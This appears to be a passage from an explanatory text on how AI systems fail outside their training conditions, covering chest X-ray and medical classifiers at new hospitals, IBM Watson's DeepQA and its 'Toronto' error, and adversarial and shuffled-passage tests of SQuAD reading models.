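In the pneumonia and COVID-19 data, the shortcut improved the test score, so ordinary training favoured it. Underspecification can cause problems even when a shortcut doesn't improve the test score. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The ten had similar AUCs on 3,712 ordinary test images. On 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than the smaller sample would explain (one-sided p = 0.007).

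Two of these networks also had almost identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the fifth. If the networks had failed only because the training data were misleading, all ten should have failed in the same way. A clinic that has tested one network on its own camera therefore cannot assume that a retrained copy will perform the same.

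### Losses across sites in 2025 and 2026

Chest X-rays still contain clues to where they came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could tell four widely used X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. The drop in performance at other hospitals now varies so much from study to study that a single average would not mean much.

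Some recent networks perform almost as well on X-rays from new collections as on those from the collection they were trained on. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* covers five networks trained on one large American collection and tested on two others, where their AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 lower than on the original. Some of the five started from DINOv3, a large model pretrained on images without labels. DINOv3 alone doesn't explain the small losses, because the network that lost least was pretrained conventionally, on labeled photographs.

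Other drops in performance are serious. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found an average AUC drop of 0.12 on outside data, whichever model the researchers used. A skin-cancer classifier in *NeuroPlast*, trained on images from Vienna, detected 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in Barcelona. General-purpose language models that accept images can also perform unevenly. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Claude detected 58% of breathing tubes in one X-ray collection and 14% in another.

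The problem may not be shrinking. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis of AI models that use scans to predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment, found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones drifted down. This gives no evidence of progress, but it is only weak evidence of a decline because different studies used different patients.

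A classifier can also be useless despite a good AUC. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH collection, one with the architecture Zech and colleagues had used. That network's average AUC over eight findings was 0.824 at Stanford, compared with 0.857 on NIH images. In Hanoi, its average over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

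But a classifier needs a threshold to give a yes or no, and Chapagai and colleagues had set theirs on NIH images. At that threshold, the network detected 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, or one case out of 121. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82, but nearly all those with edema scored below the threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. Zech and colleagues had chosen a new threshold for every test set, so they could not have seen this failure.

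The error can also go the other way. A pneumonia network in *NeuroPlast*, trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou, had an AUC of 0.949 on outside images but called about 41% of the healthy patients sick. Fixed thresholds do not always fail this badly, though. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product at its factory setting in four Turkish and Bulgarian hospitals. The product found between 64% and 91% of the visible abnormalities, depending on the type, with specificities of 82% to 98%. They had no score from the training hospitals for comparison, so the size of any drop in performance is unknown.

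The second fault McCarthy identified was that a system does not recognise its own limits. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, a network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, helped somewhat to separate correct positive findings from false ones, with AUCs of roughly 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's positive findings reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. This is useful, but a doctor would still be wrong to trust the remaining findings. Heatmaps showing which part of the image influenced the network added almost nothing.

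The study also compared two networks with radiologists on 520 findings at Stanford. Radiologists asked to mark the abnormality put their point in the right area 88.8% of the time, while the peak of the heatmap was in the right area for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. A heatmap's peak is not quite equivalent to a radiologist's deliberate mark, and because the comparison covers a single hospital, it doesn't measure how much accuracy radiologists lose when they move to another.

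### Removing the clues, adding sites and recalibrating

If a network can identify the hospital an X-ray came from, one possible response is to remove that information from its internal representation. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tried several ways of removing information about an image's source. The method that removed the most also reduced the network's usefulness the most. This result is only suggestive, because they had no verified hospital labels and relied on how the files were organised.

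Training on more sites is the more popular remedy. With dental X-rays, *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) found that networks trained at one site failed at others and that a network trained on pooled images from all the sites did best. Federated training, in which sites share what their networks have learned but not their images, came in between. But the test images were pooled from the same sites, and such a test can overstate how well a network will work elsewhere, as it did with the pneumonia network's 0.931. A fairer test would use images from a clinic that contributed no training data.

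Recalibration takes less work than retraining because it leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the thresholds, using a small number of labeled local images. *CalibCause* (2026) reports a test on diabetic eye disease, which doctors grade in five steps, so there are four thresholds to set. On an agreement score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a network trained with images from the test site scored 0.746, and one trained without them scored 0.524. Refitting the thresholds on 200 local images raised the second score to 0.597, closing about a third of the gap. The same refitting added only 0.011 to the first network's score, so most of the second network's gain came from correcting for the new site.

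If the classifier has become worse at ranking images, changing the threshold cannot help, and the hospital has to retrain some or all of the model. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes increasingly thorough ways of adapting a pretrained radiology model to a new hospital. Adjusting the model to the appearance of local images gave an AUC of about 0.714. Training a new final layer on local labels instead gave 0.768, and combining the two gave 0.786. Training a model from local data alone reached 0.804, and retraining the whole pretrained model locally reached 0.821. Pretraining therefore helped, but a hospital with enough labeled images to train its own model would have gotten better results that way than from any of the partial adaptations.

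Local corrections can also increase error. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) used 200 local labels to estimate how often a model's answers would match the reference labels at a new institution. For MedGemma, whose accuracy differed by 37 points between the old and new institutions, the best method reduced the calibration error of these estimates from 0.366 to 0.078. For CheXagent, whose accuracy differed by about 11 points, one of the more elaborate corrections raised the error from 0.113 to 0.224.

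## IBM's Watson: answering questions by scoring candidates

IBM's Watson was a question-answering system, a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In February 2011 it competed on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* and beat two of the show's most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, over two games. IBM's engineers wrote many of its parts by hand but used training examples to decide how much each part should count, so it falls somewhere between MYCIN and the X-ray networks.

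In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may respond. A right response earns money and a wrong one loses it, so contestants must judge, in about three seconds, whether they know the answer. The clues can be about almost anything. For *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues went through 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the type of answer required, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues, so writing rules for one type at a time would never have been enough. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said in answers to viewers' questions for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) that systems built from such hand-written rules are brittle and work only for the data their builders anticipated, a complaint very close to McCarthy's.

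### From one clue to several hundred candidates

IBM named the underlying software DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues explain it using clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned a month after Nixon resigned.

DeepQA starts by analysing the clue. It looks for the part that the answer would replace to make a complete statement, which here is "he". It also looks for a word that gives the type of answer, and for relations between things, here a pardon on a particular date. Sometimes the program can use a relation to look up the answer in a database, but this worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

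The program then searches a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, because it has no web access during a game. From the results it collects possible answers, such as article titles or names in a passage, and a typical clue produces several hundred of these candidates. The engineers tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. If the right answer is missing at this stage, later steps can't add it.

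Scoring every candidate thoroughly would take too long, so DeepQA first runs quick checks, such as whether a candidate is likely to be the right type of thing. Roughly 100 candidates pass. For each one, the program searches again, adding the candidate to the words of the clue, to find passages that might support it. One passage it finds for this clue is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 small programs, called scorers, then rate the evidence. Each measures one way in which a piece of evidence might support a candidate. One counts the words the clue and the passage share, giving rare words more weight. Another measures the longest similar stretches of text, such as the date. Both give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because the two names appear in the same short sentence. A third scorer compares grammatical roles. The answer to the clue must be the person who received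 the pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Nixon gets a good score and Ford a lower one.

Word matching can point to the wrong answer. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of IBM slides, gives the example of a clue about Portugal's celebration in May 1898 of the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India. The correct answer is Vasco da Gama. But a sentence about someone called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal, contains most of the same words, so word matching alone would give "Gary" as the answer.

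Other scorers use facts about places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Geographical evidence helped put Argentina first.

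Finally, DeepQA merges candidates that are the same answer in different words, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines each candidate's scores into an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The engineers built this last step by running the system on questions with known answers and training a model on the scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how training affects the result. Suppose the three passage scorers give Nixon 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and give Ford 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. If the model has learned to weight these scores 1, 1 and 2, Nixon's total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.5 and Ford's is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1. But if grammatical roles had rarely mattered in the training questions, the third weight might have been only 0.1, and Nixon would have led by just 0.07. The real model had several layers and used different weights for puzzles and for factual clues, but its weights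 also suited the kind of question it had trained on.

### No account of what happened

DeepQA's scorers rate pieces of evidence for and against a candidate, and its final step adds up the ratings. If ten passages mention Nixon's pardon, they may all raise his score, but DeepQA has no step that combines them into a story in which he resigned, Ford succeeded him and Ford then pardoned him in September 1974. Combining what several sentences say into one account of events is known as passage integration.

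Watson's scorer that compares grammatical roles does represent who did what to whom within a sentence. A sceptical blog post in The New Atlantis (2011), written just after the match, therefore seems unfair in calling Watson essentially search-engine technology with some basic language processing on top. DeepQA could also combine facts in a few ways that its engineers had planned for. One clue asked which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States was farthest north. The program could first find the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea), put the list into the clue and then answer the rest. Combining answers to separate questions in this way is different from combining the sentences of a story, which a reader has to do.

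IBM (2011) was fairly open about the limits of this approach. Its slides on Watson contrasted chess, where the rules completely define every symbol, with human language, where words are grounded only in human cognition.

Watson mostly didn't need passage integration to play *Jeopardy!* According to *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), some document in the collection usually states the answer to a clue explicitly, along with the evidence for it. The main difficulties are finding that document and picking the right words out of it, so a system that matches clues to passages suits the task very well. Whether a program can do without passage integration on other tasks is a harder question, and it comes up again with the neural networks that later learned to find answers in a given paragraph.

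### Knowing when not to buzz

Because wrong responses cost money, IBM cared about Watson's confidence as much as its accuracy. Ferrucci and colleagues measured precision, the percentage of questions a system gets right out of those it chooses to answer. They imagine two systems that each know the answers to 40% of the questions. One has perfect confidence estimates. If it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, that half includes every question it knows, so its precision is 40/50 = 80%. The other system's estimates are meaningless, so its precision stays at 40% however many questions it skips.

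Winners of past games had usually answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. By 2010 Watson could answer 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right, measured on more than 2,000 clues it had not seen before. This comparison slightly overstates Watson's advantage, because the human winners could answer only when they beat two other people to the buzzer. About 20 researchers worked for three years and ran more than 5,500 experiments to reach this level. An early version took two hours per clue on a single processor, so the engineers spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to between three and five seconds.

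The televised match was weaker evidence than the test on 2,000 clues. Two games contain few clues, and Ferrucci acknowledged to PBS that Watson was consistently fast enough to dominate the buzzer when it had an answer in time. Jennings and Rutter may well have known many of the answers Watson gave first.

### From TREC to *Jeopardy!* and back

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, when the project began. A team of four had worked on it for six years, and it was among the top three to five systems in the question-answering part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual competition. TREC questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Contestants had a week to answer 500 of them, and confidence in their answers was not one of the main measures.

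PIQUANT got about 33% of TREC questions right. Ferrucci and colleagues spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tried it on 500 randomly chosen clues, of which it got 13% right. The documents it searched contained answers to more than 90% of the clues, so missing information explains only a small part of the drop. Even on the 5% of clues where PIQUANT was most confident, it got only 47% right.

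Ferrucci and colleagues also tested OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. It had answered 45% of one year's TREC questions correctly with live web search, but scored below 15% on *Jeopardy!*. It didn't give reliable confidence estimates either. They made little effort to adapt it and admit that more work on both systems would have improved the results.

The greater difficulty of *Jeopardy!* clues is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2008, when DeepQA scored above 50% on *Jeopardy!*, it got only about 35% of the supposedly easier TREC questions right.

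| System | Built for | TREC questions | *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | TREC | about 33% | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | TREC | 45% | below 15% |
| DeepQA in 2008, before adaptation | *Jeopardy!* | about 35% | above 50% |
| DeepQA in 2008, after adaptation | both | above 60% | not reported |
| DeepQA in 2010, before adaptation | *Jeopardy!* | 51% | slightly above 67% |
| DeepQA in 2010, after adaptation | both | 67% | not reported |

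All three systems did better on the questions they were built for, as one would expect if each had become specialised. Differences in question difficulty alone could not produce this pattern.

The table also shows that DeepQA's score on TREC rose from about 35% to 51% between 2008 and 2010, before anyone adapted it to TREC, so some of the engineers' work for *Jeopardy!* must have helped with other questions. The adapted version also beat the two systems built for TREC. Ferrucci and colleagues call this "just one adaptation experiment", but they reasonably treat it as a success for their design.

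However, engineers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon had to adapt DeepQA to TREC questions. In 2008, they added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that identified the types of answer common in TREC. Then they trained a new ranking model on TREC questions, because some scorers were more useful there than in *Jeopardy!* and others were less so. Adding the new parts took only a few weeks, but a *Jeopardy!* champion could presumably have started on the TREC questions after reading the instructions.

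IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out some clues, including those that needed spoken instructions from the host. In one of these categories, the host explains that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations and that contestants must name the states. For the clue "Vain", the answer is Virginia and Indiana (VA and IN). People can follow an instruction like this the first time they hear it. An engineer could have written code for postal abbreviations, but the next category might have needed different code.

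The engineers prepared Watson for types of puzzle that came up regularly. In the Rhyme Time category, for example, the answer to a clue about where Pelé stores his ball is "soccer locker", which Watson could find by splitting the clue and looking for answers that rhyme. Puzzles made up only 2% to 3% of clues, but they usually came five at a time, and getting a whole category wrong could lose a game. For these puzzles, Watson's builders had to foresee each kind of case, as MYCIN's had. Excluding spoken instructions was fair in a contest between IBM and two champions, but it removed the part of the show that best tested whether a contestant could take on an unfamiliar task.

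### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. In Final Jeopardy, all contestants see the category, place a bet, and then answer the clue. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks.

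Ferrucci told PBS that Watson gave the category little weight because *Jeopardy!* categories often don't specify the type of answer. Earlier clues under "U.S. Cities" had asked for a game popular on ships' decks (shuffleboard, which has a tournament in St. Petersburg, Florida) and for the canal that made Rochester grow. Watson also found more evidence linking Toronto to World War II, through its Lester Pearson airport. When IBM changed the clue to begin "This U.S. city", Watson ranked Chicago first, with higher confidence.

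*IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports that he gave other possible reasons on IBM's blog. He suggested that Watson was probably confused because several places in the United States are called Toronto and because the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. These may have contributed, but the reworded clue is better evidence because it changed one thing and the answer changed too.

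Giving the category little weight was a sensible policy on average, but a person can do better by reading the category and the clue together. In the clue, "its largest airport" doesn't identify what "its" refers to, so the reader needs the category to know that it means a city. DeepQA had a general estimate of how far to trust categories, but it apparently couldn't tell that the category had to be decisive for this clue. The clue also suited DeepQA's method poorly, because answering it requires connecting Chicago with two airports and each airport with the war, and a single passage might not mention all of this.

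Watson's confidence in "Toronto" was 14%, and Chicago was second at 11%. Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy forces every contestant to respond. Rashid gives the confidence as about 30%, but the 14% figure comes from Ferrucci's written answer and is probably more reliable.

Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681. Ferrucci told PBS that Watson was well ahead with another game to come, and that its training had shown that a category's name reveals little about how hard the clue will be. This makes more sense than his comment, quoted by Rashid, praising the small bet as a sign that Watson recognised its uncertainty. That can't be quite right because, as IEEE Spectrum points out, contestants bet before they see the final clue. The question marks and the 14% are better evidence that Watson could detect a doubtful answer.

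Watson therefore had at least a partial remedy for the second fault McCarthy identified, which MYCIN's certainty factors could not provide. Its confidence was low for the clue that defeated it. Confidence scores didn't always help, though. Asked for the art period that gave a Paris museum its name, Watson buzzed and answered "Picasso". IEEE Spectrum notes that the right answer was on its list, with a low probability. Another clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, who won an Olympic gold medal in gymnastics in 1904. Watson answered "leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg.

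Some apparent blunders had simpler causes. After Jennings wrongly answered "the twenties" to one clue, Watson buzzed in and gave the same answer, "1920s". The New Atlantis listed this among Watson's errors in "worldly logic", but a reader commented that Watson had no access to Jennings's answer. It received each clue as a text file, and IBM had left out speech recognition to keep the experiment simple.

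The famous "Toronto" answer is weak evidence about brittleness. It was one wrong answer to a clue from the same show that had supplied the training questions, so it doesn't show how Watson performed on unfamiliar kinds of question or whether its confidence estimates would have been reliable on them. IBM had trained those estimates on old clues, and an estimate that is accurate in training can be badly wrong when the inputs change, as with the rule that calls everything on a beach a dog.

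### From quiz clues to patients

IBM considered medical uses for Watson from early on. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical* (2011) describes a demonstration in May 2011 in which Watson's suggested diagnosis for a patient changed from uveitis (an inflammation of the eye) to Behçet's disease and finally to Lyme disease as it received more information. The clues included blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and residence in Connecticut, and Watson's confidence in the final diagnosis was 73%. The example illustrates how new evidence changes the scores, but one case chosen for a demonstration is not evidence of accuracy.

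Moving Watson to medicine required three kinds of work, according to a medical collaborator's slides published by NIST, the American standards institute. The engineers added medical textbooks, journals and guidelines to Watson's general library, retrained the weights on medical questions, and added components for analysing medical terms and finding medical candidate answers. Similar changes had worked for TREC.

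They had 5,000 training questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. One asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel condition (the APC gene). Apart from the vocabulary, this could be a *Jeopardy!* clue. Real medical records were much messier. The slides describe inconsistent abbreviations, misspellings, text that doctors had copied from earlier notes, and problem lists that contradicted themselves. A patient's symptoms also change over time, and the collaborator thought Watson needed a way to account for this.

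Lally and colleagues, also at IBM, identified a deeper difficulty. One of their examples is a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys, whose blood contains too little haemoglobin although her red cells look normal. A doctor might reason that low haemoglobin means anaemia, that normal-looking cells narrow down the type, and that the kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone whose absence causes this type, so she is probably short of it. A medical library may well contain each of these facts, but it's unlikely to contain a document that connects them all for a patient like her.

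The medical version of Watson treated a whole description like this as one long question and scored each possible answer against it. Lally and colleagues built a second system, WatsonPaths, that splits the description into separate findings and sends Watson a question about each, such as what disease causes a particular tremor. WatsonPaths then links findings, diseases and possible final answers in a network, gives each link a strength, and calculates how well the whole network supports each final answer.

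Suppose a resting tremor indicates Parkinson's disease with a strength of 0.8 and difficulty in walking indicates it with a strength of 0.4. Treating these as independent reasons, WatsonPaths gives the disease a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.4) = 0.88.$$

MYCIN used the same formula for positive certainty factors, since 0.8 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) is also 0.88. The formula has the same weakness here when the reasons are not independent. Lally and colleagues recognise that fever is typical of Lyme disease but is not a strong independent reason to diagnose it, since many illnesses cause fever.

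Watson and WatsonPaths each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from medical test-preparation materials, none of which had been used in development. Guessing would have got about 19.8% right, and a simple search got 30.6%. Watson got 42.0% and WatsonPaths got 48.0%. On the 156 questions that directly asked for a diagnosis, Watson got 53.8% and WatsonPaths got 64.1%.

Watson did well when one phrase in a short question strongly suggested the diagnosis. According to Lally and colleagues, WatsonPaths did better when another detail ruled that diagnosis out, or when the diagnosis left a second symptom unexplained. They attribute most of the gain to this, but they also think WatsonPaths was less affected by irrelevant details in long questions. It also had some extra training data. The comparison therefore suggests that combining findings helped, but doesn't show how much of the six-point gain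 came from it. WatsonPaths still lacked a full account of the patient. Every statement in its network had to be either true or false, and reasoning explicitly about people and events would have required what they call "a major extension".

Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, suggested treatments for cancer patients. Watson was first used commercially at the centre in 2013, according to the encyclopedia article *IBM Watson*, and IBM gave up its Watson Health business in 2022. Researchers often tested the oncology system by measuring concordance, the percentage of cases in which its suggestions agreed with the treatment a hospital's specialists chose.

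Concordance is hard to interpret. If a hospital abroad disagrees with the program, the program may be wrong, or the hospital may follow different guidelines or be unable to get a certain drug. Agreement doesn't prove quality, because both could be wrong. And when specialists disagree among themselves, as MYCIN's judges did, a program's concordance depends on which of them it is compared with.

Medical programs had trouble in new hospitals long before Watson. Lally and colleagues mention a 1972 system for diagnosing abdominal pain that did about as well as experienced doctors in Leeds, where it was developed, but did not adapt successfully to other hospitals. They also cite a review of 162 medical decision-support systems, which found that systems were more likely to succeed in trials when their own developers evaluated them. A blinded comparison with the local doctors, like the one in the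 MYCIN study, would have been a fairer test of Watson for Oncology.

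## SQuAD: answering questions about a paragraph without putting it together

Watson had to search a library before it could look for an answer, but the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) leaves out the search. A program receives one paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it, and has to mark the words that answer the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released SQuAD with 107,785 questions on 536 articles, and for several years it was one of the most popular tests of machine reading.

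According to the AI Index (2021), a yearly report on the state of AI, the best program's score on SQuAD passed the human score in September 2018, just over two years after SQuAD appeared. Several groups of researchers suspected that programs could get high scores without combining information from different sentences, so they altered the paragraphs and questions to check. The programs they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and a later section covers current language models.

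### How a network marks an answer

Paid online workers each read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted the questions to be in the workers' own words, so the website disabled copying and pasting. One paragraph mentions that precipitation falls under gravity, and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a reader has to realise that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place.

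A paragraph of 120 words contains 7,260 spans, or runs of consecutive words, and the program has to choose one as its answer. BiDAF, a widely used neural network from this period, does this by choosing the first and last words. It compares the words of the question with those of the paragraph, then gives each word in the paragraph one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. Suppose the right answer is "within a cloud", and the network gives "within" a probability of 0.7 as the start and "cloud" a probability of 0.8 as the end. The span scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the program chooses it unless another span scores higher.

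Watson's software had no step for combining sentences into an account of events. BiDAF has none either, but it receives the whole paragraph at once, so it might learn to combine sentences if doing so helped it answer the training questions. The design alone doesn't show whether it does.

The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Let $P$ be the share of the marked words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ the share of the correct answer's words that the program marked. Then

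$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

usually multiplied by 100. Articles and punctuation don't count. If the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program marks "monsoon trough", both marked words are right, so $P$ is 1. They are only two of the four words that count, so $R$ is 0.5 and the F1 score is 67. That seems fair, but a program that marked "guilty" when the correct answer was "not guilty" would also score 67.

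The human score also needs careful interpretation. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three people's answers to each test question, treated the second as the human attempt and compared it with the others. This gave an F1 of 86.8, with most mismatches over which extra words to include. On a revised version of the dataset, the human score was 91.2. The workers who supplied the extra answers had a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. A score above 91.2 therefore means that a program is better than a person working quickly at matching the text other people selected, but it does not show that the program reads better than people do.

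### Jeff Dean and the Super Bowl

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested reading programs by adding a sentence to each paragraph. In their best-known example, the paragraph says that Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, and that John Elway held the previous record, having won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The program changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

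Shared words don't fully explain this error, because the sentence about Elway contains "Super", "Bowl", "XXXIII" and "38" from the question, while the new sentence contains only "quarterback" and "Bowl". A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so 37 is close to 38 and XXXIV is close to XXXIII. The new sentence also puts "Quarterback" right next to a name, while the original text never directly calls Elway a quarterback, so a reader has to work this out from the previous sentence.

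A person can reject Jeff Dean just by reading one sentence carefully, because 37 is not 38 and the Champ Bowl is not the Super Bowl. The example therefore shows that the program read imprecisely, but not that it was unable to combine sentences.

A program wrote the first draft of each distracting sentence. It changed names and numbers in the question to similar ones and replaced some other words with their opposites. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about which NBC division handles foreign television distribution. The program then took a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list and used about 50 hand-written rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five workers separately corrected the grammar of each draft, and three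 more threw out any version that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer. Jia and Liang also read 100 sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that could count as a real answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

This process left up to five sentences for each question. In the harsher test, Jia and Liang tried each sentence on a model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In the milder test, they added one at random. They ran both tests on sixteen published models using 1,000 questions and gave the same material to people.

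| F1 score | Original paragraph | One random sentence added | Worst of up to five sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

With one random sentence added, the models lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4. The models' 36.4 comes from the harsher test and the people's 89.2 from this one, so comparing those two scores would exaggerate the difference. People did worse on the harsher test largely because each question had up to five versions and a careless mistake on any of them counted. When people got a question wrong that they had previously got right, their answer came from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely.

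The reading models treated sentences as equivalent even when a small change of wording had completely changed the meaning, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability. They illustrate it with a statement that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and another that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Researchers had already found the opposite problem in image classifiers, where noise too faint for a person to see could change the label. The sentence about Gary's arrival in India could have misled Watson in the same way as the reading models, but its engineers had given it separate scorers for dates, places and grammatical roles.

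Jia and Liang also used trial and error to find ten-word strings of gibberish that misled a particular model, and these lowered the average score of four models to 6.7. A string chosen to mislead one model usually lowered the others' scores much less, whereas the grammatical sentences worked on all sixteen models.

Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. A BiDAF model trained on paragraphs with distracting sentences scored 70.4 on the harsher test, compared with 34.8 for one trained normally. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that Charles Babbage replaced Jeff Dean. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the normal one 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

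### Shuffled sentences and deleted questions

Sen and Saffari (2020) tested more directly whether models use a paragraph as a whole by putting its sentences in random order. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, they trained a separate copy of BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, on each of five datasets. TriviaQA has questions from trivia websites, Natural Questions has Google searches, QuAC has questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles, and NewsQA has questions about CNN stories. The fifth, SQuAD 2.0, adds more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, for which the program should mark nothing.

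| Dataset | Average words per passage | F1, unchanged | F1, sentences shuffled | F1, question deleted | Highest F1 of a model trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 46.7 |
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 32.7 | 48.7 |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 13.4 | 41.1 |

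Shuffling the sentences lowered the SQuAD model's score by only 5.1 points, less than the 6.1 points it lost when a word such as "really" was inserted into the questions. The TriviaQA model lost a third of its score, but not necessarily because it had been using the order of the sentences. Sen and Saffari point out that shuffling seems to do more harm to longer passages, though length can't be the whole explanation, because the Natural Questions model lost more than the SQuAD model did and had the shortest passages. This version of BERT could also process at most 384 word-pieces at once, so it had to take long articles in overlapping sections. Shuffling changed which sentences landed in the same section, and that could have lowered the TriviaQA score even if the model otherwise ignored their order.

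On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset scored highest, by between 11.7 and 24.8 points. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the answers differ in length, averaging 14 words in QuAC and 3 in SQuAD. A model that had learned to mark three words would have an F1 of only 35 on QuAC, even if those words were always among the right fourteen. Some of the models may therefore have found the right place in the text but marked too few words.

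With the question deleted, BERT scored 49.5 on SQuAD, but it scored only 22.8 when it had the question's first word. The higher score comes mainly from the unanswerable questions, which make up about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test. A program that never marks an answer gets all of them right. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) removed the questions in the same way and found that a larger version of BERT never marked an answer, for a score of 50.1. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, it scored 12.0.

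This also affects the last column of the table. A program that never answered would score about 50 on SQuAD, only a little below 53.5, the highest score by a model trained on another dataset. Sen and Saffari think SQuAD is one of the easier tests partly because such models could score that high.

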